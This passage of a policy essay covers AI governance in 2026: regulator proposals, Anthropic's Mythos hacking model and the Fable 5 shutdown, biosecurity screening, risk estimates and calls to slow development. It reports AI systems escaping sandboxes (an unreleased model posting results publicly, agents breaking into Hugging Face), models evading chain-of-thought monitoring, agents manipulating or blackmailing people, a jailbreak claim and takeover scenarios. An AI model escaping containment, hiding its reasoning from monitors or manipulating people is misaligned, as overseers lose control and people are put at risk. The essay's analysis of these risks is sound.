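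A model may be dangerous before release, unlike an aircraft, which is harmless to passengers while it stays in the hangar. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) describes an unreleased OpenAI model that received conflicting instructions about where to post the results of an experiment. The model spent an hour finding and exploiting weaknesses in the sealed environment meant to keep it off the wider internet, then posted the results publicly. A power to block deployment would not have prevented this. Amodei includes automated research among the four test areas, which suggests that he sees the problem, but the main penalty he proposes still applies to release.

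A body like FINRA depends on companies having a common interest in a trustworthy market, and on fines deterring most misconduct. FINRA's record is discouraging. In the first year after it gained the power to label high-risk brokerages as "restricted", it labelled none, although a consulting firm found at least 13 that seemed to qualify. A former head of enforcement said that some large brokerages found it cheaper to pay an occasional fine than to comply. An AI company might make the same calculation, and a fine could not undo the harm if its system helped cause a pandemic.

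Nguyen and colleagues accept that a body like FINRA could work, but see problems that FINRA never faced. A body with early access to every frontier model would soon produce findings that were themselves national security secrets, which FINRA's examiners have never done, and foreign spies would want to infiltrate it. Nguyen and colleagues would let companies pay for shared testing equipment, but think the money for defining what "safe" means should come from neutral sources. Kahn quotes Yoshua Bengio as saying that he understood the practical case for a voluntary scheme but that it needed a clear route to a compulsory one. Bengio also wanted independent audits. Kahn points out that a government could build a dangerous model for its own military without ever selling it in the United States.

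The case for Hassabis's plan is mostly practical. An industry-funded body could pay enough to hire people who understand frontier models, and the Trump administration, which opposes a licensing regime, was already considering a similar proposal. If the tests later became compulsory, the plan would be close to Amodei's, which would also allow private testers under government supervision.

The nuclear comparison fits the international side of the danger best. IAEA inspectors check that states don't secretly divert nuclear material to weapons, which is possible because the material is scarce, physical and countable. Model weights are a computer file, which a thief could copy without removing the original. Advanced chips are a closer match for uranium, since few factories can make them. But Altman's offer, as SiliconANGLE quotes it, is to share the technology with those who follow the rules.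 That should appeal to a country without frontier models but mean much less to China, which already has capable developers.

The IAEA also has less power than Altman wants for his organisation. It can report a violation to the UN Security Council but cannot halt a country's programme itself, let alone slow the whole field. And it belongs to the UN system, while Altman wants American leadership. Wendy Hall, a computer scientist at the University of Southampton, and her co-writers said his forum would be better than leaving each country to improvise, but argued that AI was too important to leave to a handful of companies or powerful states. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) made a similar argument about the companies' proposal to the G7 and called for enforcement and a role for civil society.

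### Other developers

Support for Hassabis's proposed standards body extended well beyond the three companies. According to Kahn, Mustafa Suleyman, who co-founded DeepMind and now runs Microsoft AI, endorsed it, as did Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive. Elon Musk, who owns a rival developer, xAI, called it "a thoughtful framework overall". His approval of a plan from Google's own laboratory is notable because he had helped to found OpenAI partly out of fear that Google would control very powerful AI. However, his approval doesn't commit him to anything, since the body would be voluntary and doesn't exist yet.

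Meta has moved furthest from its position in 2023, when its leaders did not sign the extinction statement. Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, signed the July statement about preparing for a slowdown. Axios heard that Mark Zuckerberg was writing a memo of his own.

The Future of Life Institute tried to compare such positions systematically in its summer 2025 *AI Safety Index*, which covered seven companies, including Meta, xAI and the Chinese developers Zhipu and DeepSeek. One indicator records whether a company's leaders openly acknowledge extreme risks and explain them to the public and policymakers. The institute's staff collected public evidence and sent the companies a questionnaire. A panel of outside experts then graded each company on broad areas of conduct, so this indicator has no separate score. Anthropic came first overall with a C+, and no company earned more than a D for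 its plans to prevent an existential catastrophe.

The institute is not neutral about what leaders ought to say. It called for a pause in 2023, and in October 2025 it organised a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public strongly supports it. Its indicator counts public acknowledgement of extreme risk as good conduct, so a chief executive who warns of extinction while racing to build the technology would score higher than one who sincerely thinks the risk is negligible.

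Zhipu and DeepSeek failed overall. The institute cautioned that Chinese companies work under state regulation and have less of a tradition of publishing their own safety policies, so their silence is weak evidence of what their leaders believe. Zhipu did sign the Seoul commitments. In China, the most prominent statements on AI's direction come from the government. Kahn reports that in July President Xi Jinping praised open-source AI and said no single country should dominate the technology.

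### Criticism of the reasoning

Much of the criticism of Amodei's January essay was about his motives. Quartz read it partly as a "positioning statement" that presented Anthropic as the only company voicing its worries, and Futurism's *In Excelsis AI* was also sceptical. His arguments could still be sound even if both are right about why he wrote it.

A stronger objection is that the thought experiment assumes the 50 million geniuses from the start, which skips the question of whether they will appear. Amodei supports the assumption with a trend and a feedback loop, but he admitted at Davos that AI cannot speed up every part of the loop, since chips take time to make and models take time to train. The objection has weakened since January because models have kept improving quickly.

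Amodei is less convincing when he argues that its intelligence would give the country of geniuses a "fairly good shot" at taking over the world if it chose to. States also win wars with factories, fuel and soldiers, and a data centre depends on people outside it for electricity and repairs. Amodei replies that AI could take over existing robots, speed up the building of new ones, or pay and manipulate humans. These are all possible, but he doesn't show that they would work quickly enough against governments trying to stop them.

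Amodei's policy towards China could also create what scholars of international relations call a "security dilemma", in which one state's defensive measures look like preparations for attack, so its rival arms itself and both end up less safe. If democracies withhold chips to gain a decisive lead in what Amodei considers the main source of military power, China's leaders have good reason to race harder and to distrust any safety agreement. Amodei admits that building carefully conflicts with staying ahead of authoritarian states, but he doesn't consider that trying to stay ahead might itself speed up the race.

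Other critics think Amodei is too calm. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, objects to Amodei's description of some more worried people as "quasi-religious" and "sensationalistic". He sees this as a way to lower their status without answering them. The objection is partly unfair, because Amodei does set out the argument that AI will inevitably seek power and gives reasons for rejecting it. But Amodei answers a version in which catastrophe is certain, and gives only one sentence of disagreement to the view that it is probable.

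Mowshowitz also complains that Amodei considers only modest gains in ability, up to the level of the geniuses, and then writes as though progress mostly stops. This is a real gap, because Amodei himself thinks that AI may be building its own successors within a year or two. If so, the country of geniuses would be a brief stage, and its members would soon be designing systems more capable than themselves. Several of Amodei's remedies, such as shaping a model's character and inspecting its inner workings, depend on people being able to understand the system, and he gives little reason to think they still could a few generations later.

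## The Mythos model, the bioweapons letter and the G7 summit

In June 2026, Amodei argued that the risks of AI had arrived, citing mainly the hacking ability of one Anthropic model, Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic had announced it on 7 April. Within ten weeks, President Trump signed an order about such models, and his Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw two newer models.

### What Anthropic said about Mythos

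Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), which announced the model, said that AI could now outdo all but the most skilled people at finding software vulnerabilities and writing code to exploit them. In a few weeks, Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities unknown to the software's developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser.

Anthropic described three examples in detail. The first was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash any machine running the system just by connecting to it. The second was a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used video program. Automated tools had tested the line of code containing it five million times without catching the flaw. In the third, the model combined several flaws in Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, to turn an ordinary user's access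 into complete control of the machine.

The maintainers had already fixed all three. For many of the others, Anthropic published only a cryptographic hash, a short string computed from the hidden details. Once a fix was out, the company could reveal the details, and anyone could check that they produced the same string. Until then, outsiders had to trust Anthropic about most of the "thousands".

Anthropic did not release the model to the public. It gave access to 11 partner organisations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 others that maintain critical software, and it offered them up to $100 million of free use. Anthropic wanted the partners to find and fix flaws in their software before other developers had equally capable models. It still hoped to sell models of this class widely once it had safeguards that could block the models' most dangerous answers.

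The company warned that if such capabilities spread to careless or hostile users, the fallout for economies, public safety and national security "could be severe", but it did not quantify the harm. The warning was much narrower than the extinction statement Amodei had signed in 2023, and much easier to check, because it concerned an existing model that other people could test.

### What outside testers found

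The same month, the British government's AI Security Institute published *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, which reports that the model solved 73% of expert-level hacking puzzles. No model could solve any of these puzzles before April 2025. The institute also built a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, which would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Anthropic's previous best model.

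The Mythos model failed a simulation called Cooling Tower, which involves computers that run industrial equipment. A month later, the institute tested a newer version, which finished Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts and the company network simulation in 6, according to *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026). Cooling Tower is more relevant to extreme risk than the company network simulation because it is closer to an attack on infrastructure.

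Both simulations were easier than a real attack. They had no human defenders, the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms, and the testers gave it access to the network at the start. The testers concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended systems by itself, but they could not tell whether it would succeed against well-defended ones.

By June some sceptics thought Anthropic had exaggerated. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had similar scores on several tests, and its release had caused no disaster. *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), from the research group Epoch AI, reviewed the public evidence and found that some of these comparisons used an early version of Mythos Preview, weaker than the one Anthropic's partners received. Epoch combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of which measure how well a model builds exploits. On this combined measure, the partners' version was about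 seven months ahead of the trend (plausible range: 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

The evidence on *finding* flaws was less clear. At 21 organisations whose records Epoch AI examined, the number of serious vulnerabilities in May was 262% above the 2025 level. But the partners were also spending far more on the search, so an older model with the same budget might have found many of the same flaws. The maintainers of curl, a heavily checked piece of software, had already used other AI tools on it. Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms, and the lead maintainer saw no evidence that it did better than the earlier tools.

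The exploits are therefore stronger evidence of a leap than the thousands of flaws, the most quoted part of Anthropic's announcement. They were also what had worried the company most. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, wrote that the model could turn flaws into working components of an attack and then combine them into a complete one. Epoch concluded that the danger was more than hype and that wide access to such models would force software makers to repair flaws much faster.

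### The executive order of 2 June

Trump responded with Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). He gave several agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework for "covered frontier models". Participating developers would give the government access to such models for up to 30 days before giving them to other "trusted partners", which the developers and the government would choose together. The director of the National Security Agency would decide which models were covered, using a classified test of their cyber capabilities.

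Trump also ordered a clearinghouse where agencies, AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure would coordinate finding and fixing software flaws. It resembled Project Glasswing on a national scale. He described the danger more mildly than Anthropic did, writing that advanced AI made the country stronger but raised "new national security considerations".

The order has no provisions on biological weapons or loss of control. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* describes an apparent shift, continued in this order, from AI safety (such as making systems share human values) to AI security (such as protection from cyberattacks). Trump wrote that nothing in the order's section on frontier models authorised "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

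### Nineteen days without Fable 5

Ten days later, on the evening of 12 June, his commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, used export controls to bar all foreign nationals from two models that Anthropic had just released. Fable 5 was available to the public, with safeguards against misuse for hacking, and Mythos 5 was its restricted counterpart. The ban covered foreign nationals who lived in the United States and those who worked for Anthropic. The company could not reliably check its customers' nationality, so it cut off everyone's access to both models.

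An official told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that another company had claimed it could "jailbreak" Mythos, or get around its safeguards. According to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*, the company was Amazon and the model was Fable 5. The official also said that the administration had unsuccessfully asked Anthropic to pause the release, and that the model had to stay locked down until the government strengthened its own defences.

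Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) replied that the technique amounted to asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. In the demonstration Anthropic reviewed, this had turned up a few minor, known vulnerabilities that other public models could also find. Anthropic argued that no frontier developer could release a new model if the government applied the same standard to everyone. More than 100 cybersecurity leaders made the same point about the capability in an open letter.

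On the public evidence, Anthropic had the better technical argument, though the government never published its own. Officials had some reason to be alarmed by a report of a hole in the safeguards, because Anthropic had told them in April that models of this kind needed better safeguards before a general release. But their remedy was poorly suited to the danger, because American criminals can use a jailbreak as easily as foreign criminals can. The decision is also hard to separate from the administration's other dispute with Anthropic. The Pentagon had labelled the company a supply-chain risk in March, and the two sides were still in court over it.

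The government backed down in stages. On 26 June it let a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers use Mythos 5 again, as Fortune (2026) reported. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, but Mythos 5 remained limited to approved American organisations. Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks itself, coordinate with the government on future models and report malicious activity.

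OpenAI was more cautious. On 26 June it released GPT-5.6 to only a few partners. Altman wrote that he had planned an open launch but that the government had asked for a limited one. The administration approved the full release in July. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that these steps together amount to licensing. OpenAI had no legal duty to wait, but it had just seen a competitor face consequences for not waiting.

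"De facto licensing" seems a fair description of that summer, although it rests on only two cases. Outsiders cannot easily judge whether the practice has become routine, because the administration reportedly finished its framework in early August but did not publish it. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) announced a lawsuit by the campaign group Protect Democracy to obtain information about the framework. In October, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) listed basic questions that were still unanswered, such as which models the framework covers and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

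Anthropic had asked for the government to have a similar power, but under a law with a clear and fair process. Amodei's June essay called for a government able to block dangerous releases, and the company repeated the point on the night of the shutdown. The Atlantic Council's article proposed a law that would require the government to publish its criteria, give Congress a written finding within 48 hours of an emergency order, and renew the order with new evidence after 30 days or let it lapse.

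### The letter on synthetic DNA

On 4 June, two days after Trump signed his order, the heads of the same companies wrote to Congress asking for a law to require screening and recordkeeping for the synthesis of DNA and RNA. The letter appears in *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), a think tank that helped to organise it. Altman, Amodei and Hassabis signed, as did Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft AI and Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer. Other signatories included the Nobel laureate David Baker, former national security officials, and executives of companies that make DNA to order.

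Scientists have known for more than two decades how to rebuild some viruses from strands of DNA, and laboratories can order these strands online. The signatories wanted Congress to require sellers to check every order for dangerous sequences, verify that the customer is legitimate and keep records, so that investigators could trace a pathogen to its source. Makers of the machines that produce DNA would have to screen too. Many large sellers already do this voluntarily. But *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain*, from IFP, another of the organisers, says tests have repeatedly shown that a determined buyer can go to a company that screens badly or not at all.

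Semafor reported that the chief executives had called for laws to prevent people from using AI to create biological weapons. That was their purpose, but the law they requested would regulate the sale of DNA and place no requirements on AI developers. Executives can more easily support rules for an industry other than their own, although leaders of the DNA industry also signed the letter.

The signatories also wrote that the case for screening "does not depend on any particular view of AI". This helps explain why Amodei and Sayash Kapoor, a co-author of the book *AI Snake Oil*, both signed. In 2023 Hendrycks had gathered signatures by naming a danger without proposing remedies. The organisers of the 2026 letter instead proposed a detailed remedy without estimating how large the danger was.

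### Can a model teach a novice virology?

The letter's main evidence about AI was that models "now outperform PhD-level virologists" on questions about difficult laboratory procedures in the virologists' own fields. The signatories immediately added that the evidence about present-day threats was "genuinely mixed". Christine Wormuth, who signed as head of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, wrote slightly more cautiously that AI outperforms "many" such virologists.

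The comparison matches the results in *Virology Capabilities Test* (Götting et al., 2025), the source of the 94% figure given earlier for OpenAI's o3 model. The test has 322 questions about problems that come up in virology laboratories, many with images, and each expert was given questions from their own speciality. The experts could search the internet and got about 22% right, while o3 got about 44%. "Many" is the better word because a few experts still beat the model, and the model was wrong more often than it was right.

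An AI model's high score on test questions does not show that a novice could do the work with its help. Two studies from 2026 tested novices directly, with very different results. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang and colleagues found that novices with AI models were about four times as accurate on computer-based biology problems as those with only the internet.

Hong and colleagues, in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, had 153 novices attempt harmless tasks in a real laboratory that together resembled the steps for making a virus from genetic material. About 5% of the people with AI models completed the core series of tasks, compared with about 7% of those with only the internet, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The AI group did somewhat better on most individual tasks. The researchers estimated that AI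 made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, but their range of plausible values included no benefit.

The laboratory study is the best reason to doubt that the models of mid-2025 could enable a novice to make a weapon. It is weaker evidence about the models of late 2026, which are much more capable. So few people in either group finished that the study could also have missed a modest effect on completion. It also tested only beginners, and people with a little training might gain more from the same advice. The Decoder's headline, *AI can now coach amateur virologists*, is a stronger claim than any in the letter. Coaching is plausible, but the laboratory results suggest that, at least in 2025, it did not make up for a lack of practice.

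### What 272 researchers thought

In July, Axios reported that when it asked AI leaders in private what they feared most, almost all named a pathogen that spreads too widely and quickly to stop. Axios called this scenario plausible but not likely. It supported the story with a new study by the research group MIT FutureTech and the University of Queensland, in which 272 researchers assessed 24 risks from AI.

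The researchers gave the highest-ranked risk, dangerous capabilities in AI systems, a 12% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030. This category includes help with chemical and biological weapons. They gave AI-enabled weapons and other means of mass harm the same chance. Both estimates are for a scenario in which people try to reduce the risk, and they rose above 20% without those efforts.

A catastrophe in this study meant more than a million deaths *or* more than $100 billion of damage, and the second condition is far easier to meet. Anthropic has estimated that cybercrime may already cost the world about $500 billion a year. If AI raised that by more than a fifth, and the researchers counted losses spread over a year, it would have caused a "catastrophe" without killing anyone. So the 12% is not an estimate of the chance that a million people die. The two figures also can't simply be added,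 because an engineered virus could belong to both categories.

The estimates are useful mainly as a record of how worried these researchers were. Nobody can check them against past cases, because the event they describe has never happened. The agreement Axios found among AI leaders is even weaker evidence, because those leaders talk to one another and read the same work.

### Lunch at Évian

Altman, Amodei and Hassabis raised their concerns with the G7 leaders at a working lunch in Évian on 17 June, at the end of the summit. Fable 5 had been offline for five days, and the shutdown had alarmed some Western governments because it showed that Washington could cut off technology they relied on. According to people familiar with the talks, nobody at the lunch mentioned the shutdown directly.

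The three men agreed that governments had little time. Amodei said AI would be better than humans at everything within one or two years, Altman expected systems of "astonishing power" in about the same time, and Hassabis spoke of three to five years. They focused on cyberattacks, biological terrorism, nuclear threats and war, and barely mentioned jobs or inequality. Amodei's essays list similar dangers but also include economic ones.

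They disagreed about who should control the technology. Amodei argued for his coalition of democracies, which would isolate adversaries such as China. Altman wanted everyone on Earth to have the technology once guardrails were in place. He warned that the real risks of AI could become an excuse for concentrating power in a few hands, and told the leaders, "Do not cede your responsibilities to AI labs like mine." Hassabis outlined an early version of the standards body he proposed publicly in July, and said it could revise its rules every three months.

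Keir Starmer, the British prime minister, accepted that standards were urgent but did not choose between these plans. He said governments would lose public consent if they could not protect children and free speech while AI advanced.

The leaders promised closer ties on AI and discussed a scheme for "trusted partners", according to iTnews' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI*. Trump's order had used the same phrase for the organisations that would get early access to covered models. If the G7 scheme works similarly, America's allies would gain some assurance of access to frontier models, which the export controls had just shown they lacked. That would help with their dependence on Washington but would not in itself make the models safer.

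### The cryptography statement of 5 December

Almost six months later, Anthropic and OpenAI warned in *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026) that each company, while testing unreleased models, had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Cryptography keeps messages, payments and passwords secret and lets computers confirm who they are communicating with. A programmer can fix a flaw in one program with an update, but a weakness in a widely used cryptographic method affects every system that relies on it.

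The companies told the US government about the weaknesses before telling the public. They did not name any algorithms or reveal their methods, since either could help an attacker. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer American standards for post-quantum cryptography, which are meant to withstand future quantum computers. Both companies brought their own move to those standards forward to the first half of 2027.

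This secrecy makes the statement harder for outsiders to check than the Mythos announcement, which came with three repaired flaws that anyone could examine. But governments had acted on the discovery or confirmed it. On 2 December the National Security Agency had urged operators of the most sensitive American networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to the new standards. The Record reported in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026) that Britain's cybersecurity agency, which the Americans had briefed, said the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms now in use. The British agency too saw no immediate threat.

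According to the news site Bloomingbit, the Financial Times reported that the findings do not break RSA-2048, a standard that protects much online finance. The price of Bitcoin, which depends on cryptography to show who owns what, still fell sharply.

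## The calls from AI companies in 2026 to slow development

In January 2026 Amodei called it "fundamentally untenable" to stop AI or slow it substantially. Over the summer, AI began doing much more of the work of building the next AI, and some of OpenAI's systems broke into another company's computers. On 12 September Amodei wrote, "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models." Within a day, the heads of three rival developers had agreed with him.

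In June, Anthropic had said that it would favour a pause only if several well-funded frontier developers, based in more than one country, stopped on equal terms (Fortune, 2026). Nobody had a way to arrange such an agreement or check that everyone was keeping it.

### The July statement

On 28 July employees of the frontier developers published a short statement called "Pacing the Frontier". According to The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026), they argued that leading companies might be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities could then grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control them. They added that competition prevents any company or country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the missing "technical and governance tools".

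Nolan (2026) explained in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that they wanted the tools for a slowdown in case one ever became necessary, but did not ask for an immediate one.

In *Pacing the Frontier*, the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) saved a copy of the list that day with 1,134 signatures, 267 of them anonymous. The total later reached 1,324, according to the programmer Simon Willison. Amodei and four of his co-founders signed, as did OpenAI's chief scientist and chief research officer and the head of AI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind.

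All of them signed as individuals. OpenAI added its own statement, which Mowshowitz quotes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The company said it believed that "at some point in the future" AI development might accelerate so much that the world would need to pace it.

Seventy of the early signatories left public comments, and The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* found that they disagreed with each other. The 2023 extinction statement had also attracted people with different views by saying little. The signatories of the July statement at least asked a government to act, even if only to prepare.

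### OpenAI's pause and "An Alien Mind"

According to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, a group of OpenAI's agents (AI models that carry out tasks on their own) left the environment the company had set up for them in July and entered the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused parts of its frontier-model development. Anthropic and Meta soon disclosed similar incidents with their own models. ABC7's *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026) notes that people had disabled some guardrails in the OpenAI and Anthropic cases. The incidents are therefore better evidence of what such models can do than of how often they would do it in normal use.

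On 6 September, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, made a detailed case for slowing down in *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026). He writes that over any period of several years, AI has become more intelligent as developers have trained it on larger computers. He expects gains in the next few years to be at least as large as the recent ones, with AI increasingly driving its own development. But developers do not design these systems in detail, and each large training run is an experiment that sometimes surprises them.

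Pachocki then argues that alignment may not keep up. Developers can try to make a model pursue the goal it is given, or try to give it values that hold when instructions are unclear, the situation is new or nobody is watching. He worries more about the values, because a smarter model works in situations less like its training. One way to teach values is to reward good behaviour during training, which works well on average but depends on the training having covered the right situations. The agents at Hugging Face kept to a rule against manipulating people, yet did other things that went against what OpenAI had taught them elsewhere. Another way is to train a model on material that encourages a good character, but if developers then push it to achieve very hard objectives, it can learn to bend its well-meaning reasoning to suit them.

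Developers who can't be sure that a model's values will hold need to watch what it does. OpenAI relies mainly on chain-of-thought monitoring, or reading the reasoning a model writes out as it works. The company rewards good results and tries not to grade the reasoning, so that training gives the model no direct incentive to hide bad intentions there. Pachocki reports that this method is becoming less reliable for several reasons. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AIs, some of which OpenAI has to supervise. They are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning. They can also do more without writing out any reasoning for a monitor to read.

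Pachocki concludes that developers should scale up their systems only as far as their confidence in safety allows. He wants safety frameworks to become widely mandated standards, enforced by auditors, government agencies or international bodies. He believes no developer has solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer", and hopes voluntary slowdowns will become common until shared standards exist.

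The argument is persuasive, particularly on monitoring, where OpenAI has little reason to exaggerate the weakness of its own main safety tool. Its conclusion is harder to act on because "much longer" could mean two months or two years, and Pachocki doesn't say how much confidence would be enough or how to measure it.

He also thinks the strongest argument for continuing to train much smarter models quickly is that people will need them for defence. Models are becoming superhuman at breaking into computer systems, and he expects some agents to pursue their own goals by bargaining with, tricking or blackmailing people. Defenders would need powerful AI to secure infrastructure, invent new kinds of protection and stop rogue agents as they act.

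The defensive AI must also be aligned. If nobody can confirm that a much smarter model has good values, building one in a hurry could add to the danger it was supposed to counter. Some defensive work can also start without a smarter model. Pachocki himself writes of a "narrow window" for using the best available models to tighten security. So the need for defence is a better reason to give defenders today's models quickly than to train the next ones quickly.

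Pachocki warns against treating defence as "an excuse for recklessness". But he keeps OpenAI's research directed towards recursive self-improvement, because he thinks this is the only way to stay at the frontier. OpenAI released its Astra model three days before the essay was published, and announced on the day of publication that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern".

### A resignation and two warnings

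On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had moved from OpenAI to Anthropic, announced he was leaving. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that they were "gambling with our lives" by racing to build superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). His post drew more than 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*.

It became bigger news when Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, publicly agreed. "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans," he wrote, and he put the chance at more than 10% within the next decade. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but said it had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to have one.

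Paul Christiano, who used to lead alignment work at OpenAI, joined the company's board and safety committee the next day. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026) reported his warning of a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". If people built superintelligence without more robust alignment, he expected them to lose control of it permanently, in which case "most people could die".

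Christiano gave no percentage, and his prediction depends on somebody building superintelligence before alignment improves. Still, Semafor describes him as a longtime believer that AI would develop fairly gradually and that people would make it safe, so a new warning from him is more informative than another one from someone who has always expected disaster.

### What "10 percent" means

Hubinger's figure is a judgement. Engineers can say that one flight in several million crashes because they have counted flights and crashes. Nobody can do that for human extinction, so the figure is how likely Hubinger thinks it is after weighing evidence that other people weigh differently. The estimate is also almost impossible to test, because he already considers it likelier that humanity will still be here in 2036, and nobody could check the estimate after an extinction.

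Axios asks readers to imagine Boeing's head of safety announcing a 10% chance that the next generation of aircraft would end in catastrophe. The comparison explains why people outside the industry were so alarmed. But Boeing would base such a figure on tests and crash records, while Axios notes that inside an AI lab, 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty.

A ten-year figure is easier to compare with others as a yearly rate. If the chance of extinction is *h* each year, the chance of surviving all ten years is (1 − *h*)^10. A 10% chance of extinction over the decade makes this 0.9, so *h* = 1 − 0.9^(1/10), or about 1.05% a year. The rate would probably not be constant, since Hubinger is mainly worried about systems that do not exist yet. If all the danger fell in the second half of the decade, the rate would be zero for the first five years and about 2.1% a year for the next five.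 Hubinger said *more* than 10%, so these rates are minimums.

Larger groups have tended to give lower figures. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. The median answer was a 5% chance of human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, though one version of the question had a median of 10%. The Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in 2022 that included AI experts and "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of predicting world events. The experts' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 3%, and the superforecasters' was 0.38%.

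| Who | Estimate | Of what | By when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger, 2026 | More than 10% | Human extinction | Within a decade |
| Geoffrey Hinton | 10–20% | Human extinction | Not stated |
| Elon Musk | Up to 20% | AI catastrophe | Not stated |
| Dario Amodei, 2025 | 25% | Things going "really, really badly" | Not stated |
| AI researchers, 2023 survey | 5% (median) | Extinction or similar loss of power | Not stated |
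| AI experts, 2022 tournament | 3% (median) | Human extinction | 2100 |
| Superforecasters, 2022 tournament | 0.38% (median) | Human extinction | 2100 |

If the risk is the same every year, the tournament experts' figure comes to about 0.04% a year and the superforecasters' to about 0.005%. Hubinger's rate is roughly 27 times the experts' and 200 times the superforecasters'.

Some of this gap comes from differences between the questions. Amodei's "really, really badly" could include disasters that most people survive, and the 12% estimate from the study of 272 researchers, described earlier, included purely financial disasters. Some of it also comes from timing. The tournament took place before ChatGPT was released, and most of its participants would have found the AI of 2026 hard to imagine.

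Who is asked matters at least as much. Somebody who thinks AI might kill everyone is more likely to take a job in alignment, so the head of an alignment team is not a typical AI researcher, although he also knows the problem better than most. Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that resolve within a year or so, which is weak evidence that they can predict the rest of the century. No group is neutral enough for its estimate to settle the matter. Still, even the superforecasters put the chance of everyone dying at about one in 260, which is more than enough to justify spending money on prevention.

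### What Amodei promised and what he asked for

Amodei (2026) published *We Must Pace the Frontier* four days after Coxon's post and gave two reasons for changing his mind. The first was that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The second was that he thought the agents in the Hugging Face incident could have done catastrophic damage if they had been more capable and just as badly aligned. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a group of such agents might take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause perhaps hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. That would meet even the high financial threshold in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework.

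He also said he had not supported a pause in 2023 because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of later ones. He compared studying them to learning human psychology from "experiments on bacteria". Current models do show the problems that researchers need to solve. He thought an extra year or two before models became critically capable could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers used it to improve alignment.

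| Step | What Amodei proposed | Anthropic's own commitment in September |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Outsiders with ongoing, employee-like access check each developer's safety practices and report incidents | Yes, whatever other companies do |
| Coordination among democracies | Developers agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress | None alone |
| Global coordination | Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones | None alone |

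Anthropic promised to let outsiders watch it, but in the three-step plan it did not promise to train any model more slowly. Amodei said that pacing did not mean halting training or technical progress.

The evaluators could still be important to a slowdown, because a company has little reason to trust a rival's promise that nobody can check. Amodei compares them with the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks, although those supervisors have legal authority and Anthropic's evaluators are there because the company let them in. *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (Nolan, 2026) describes the access as permanent, but Amodei wanted governments to make it compulsory for other frontier companies.

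As Amodei acknowledges, competition law generally forbids rivals to agree among themselves to hold back their products, so companies would need the government's help to coordinate. In a letter of 4 September on the website of the New York State Assembly (2026), state lawmakers called on all frontier developers to negotiate a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" that third parties could verify. They said the framework should not replace government action.

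### Why not just slow down?

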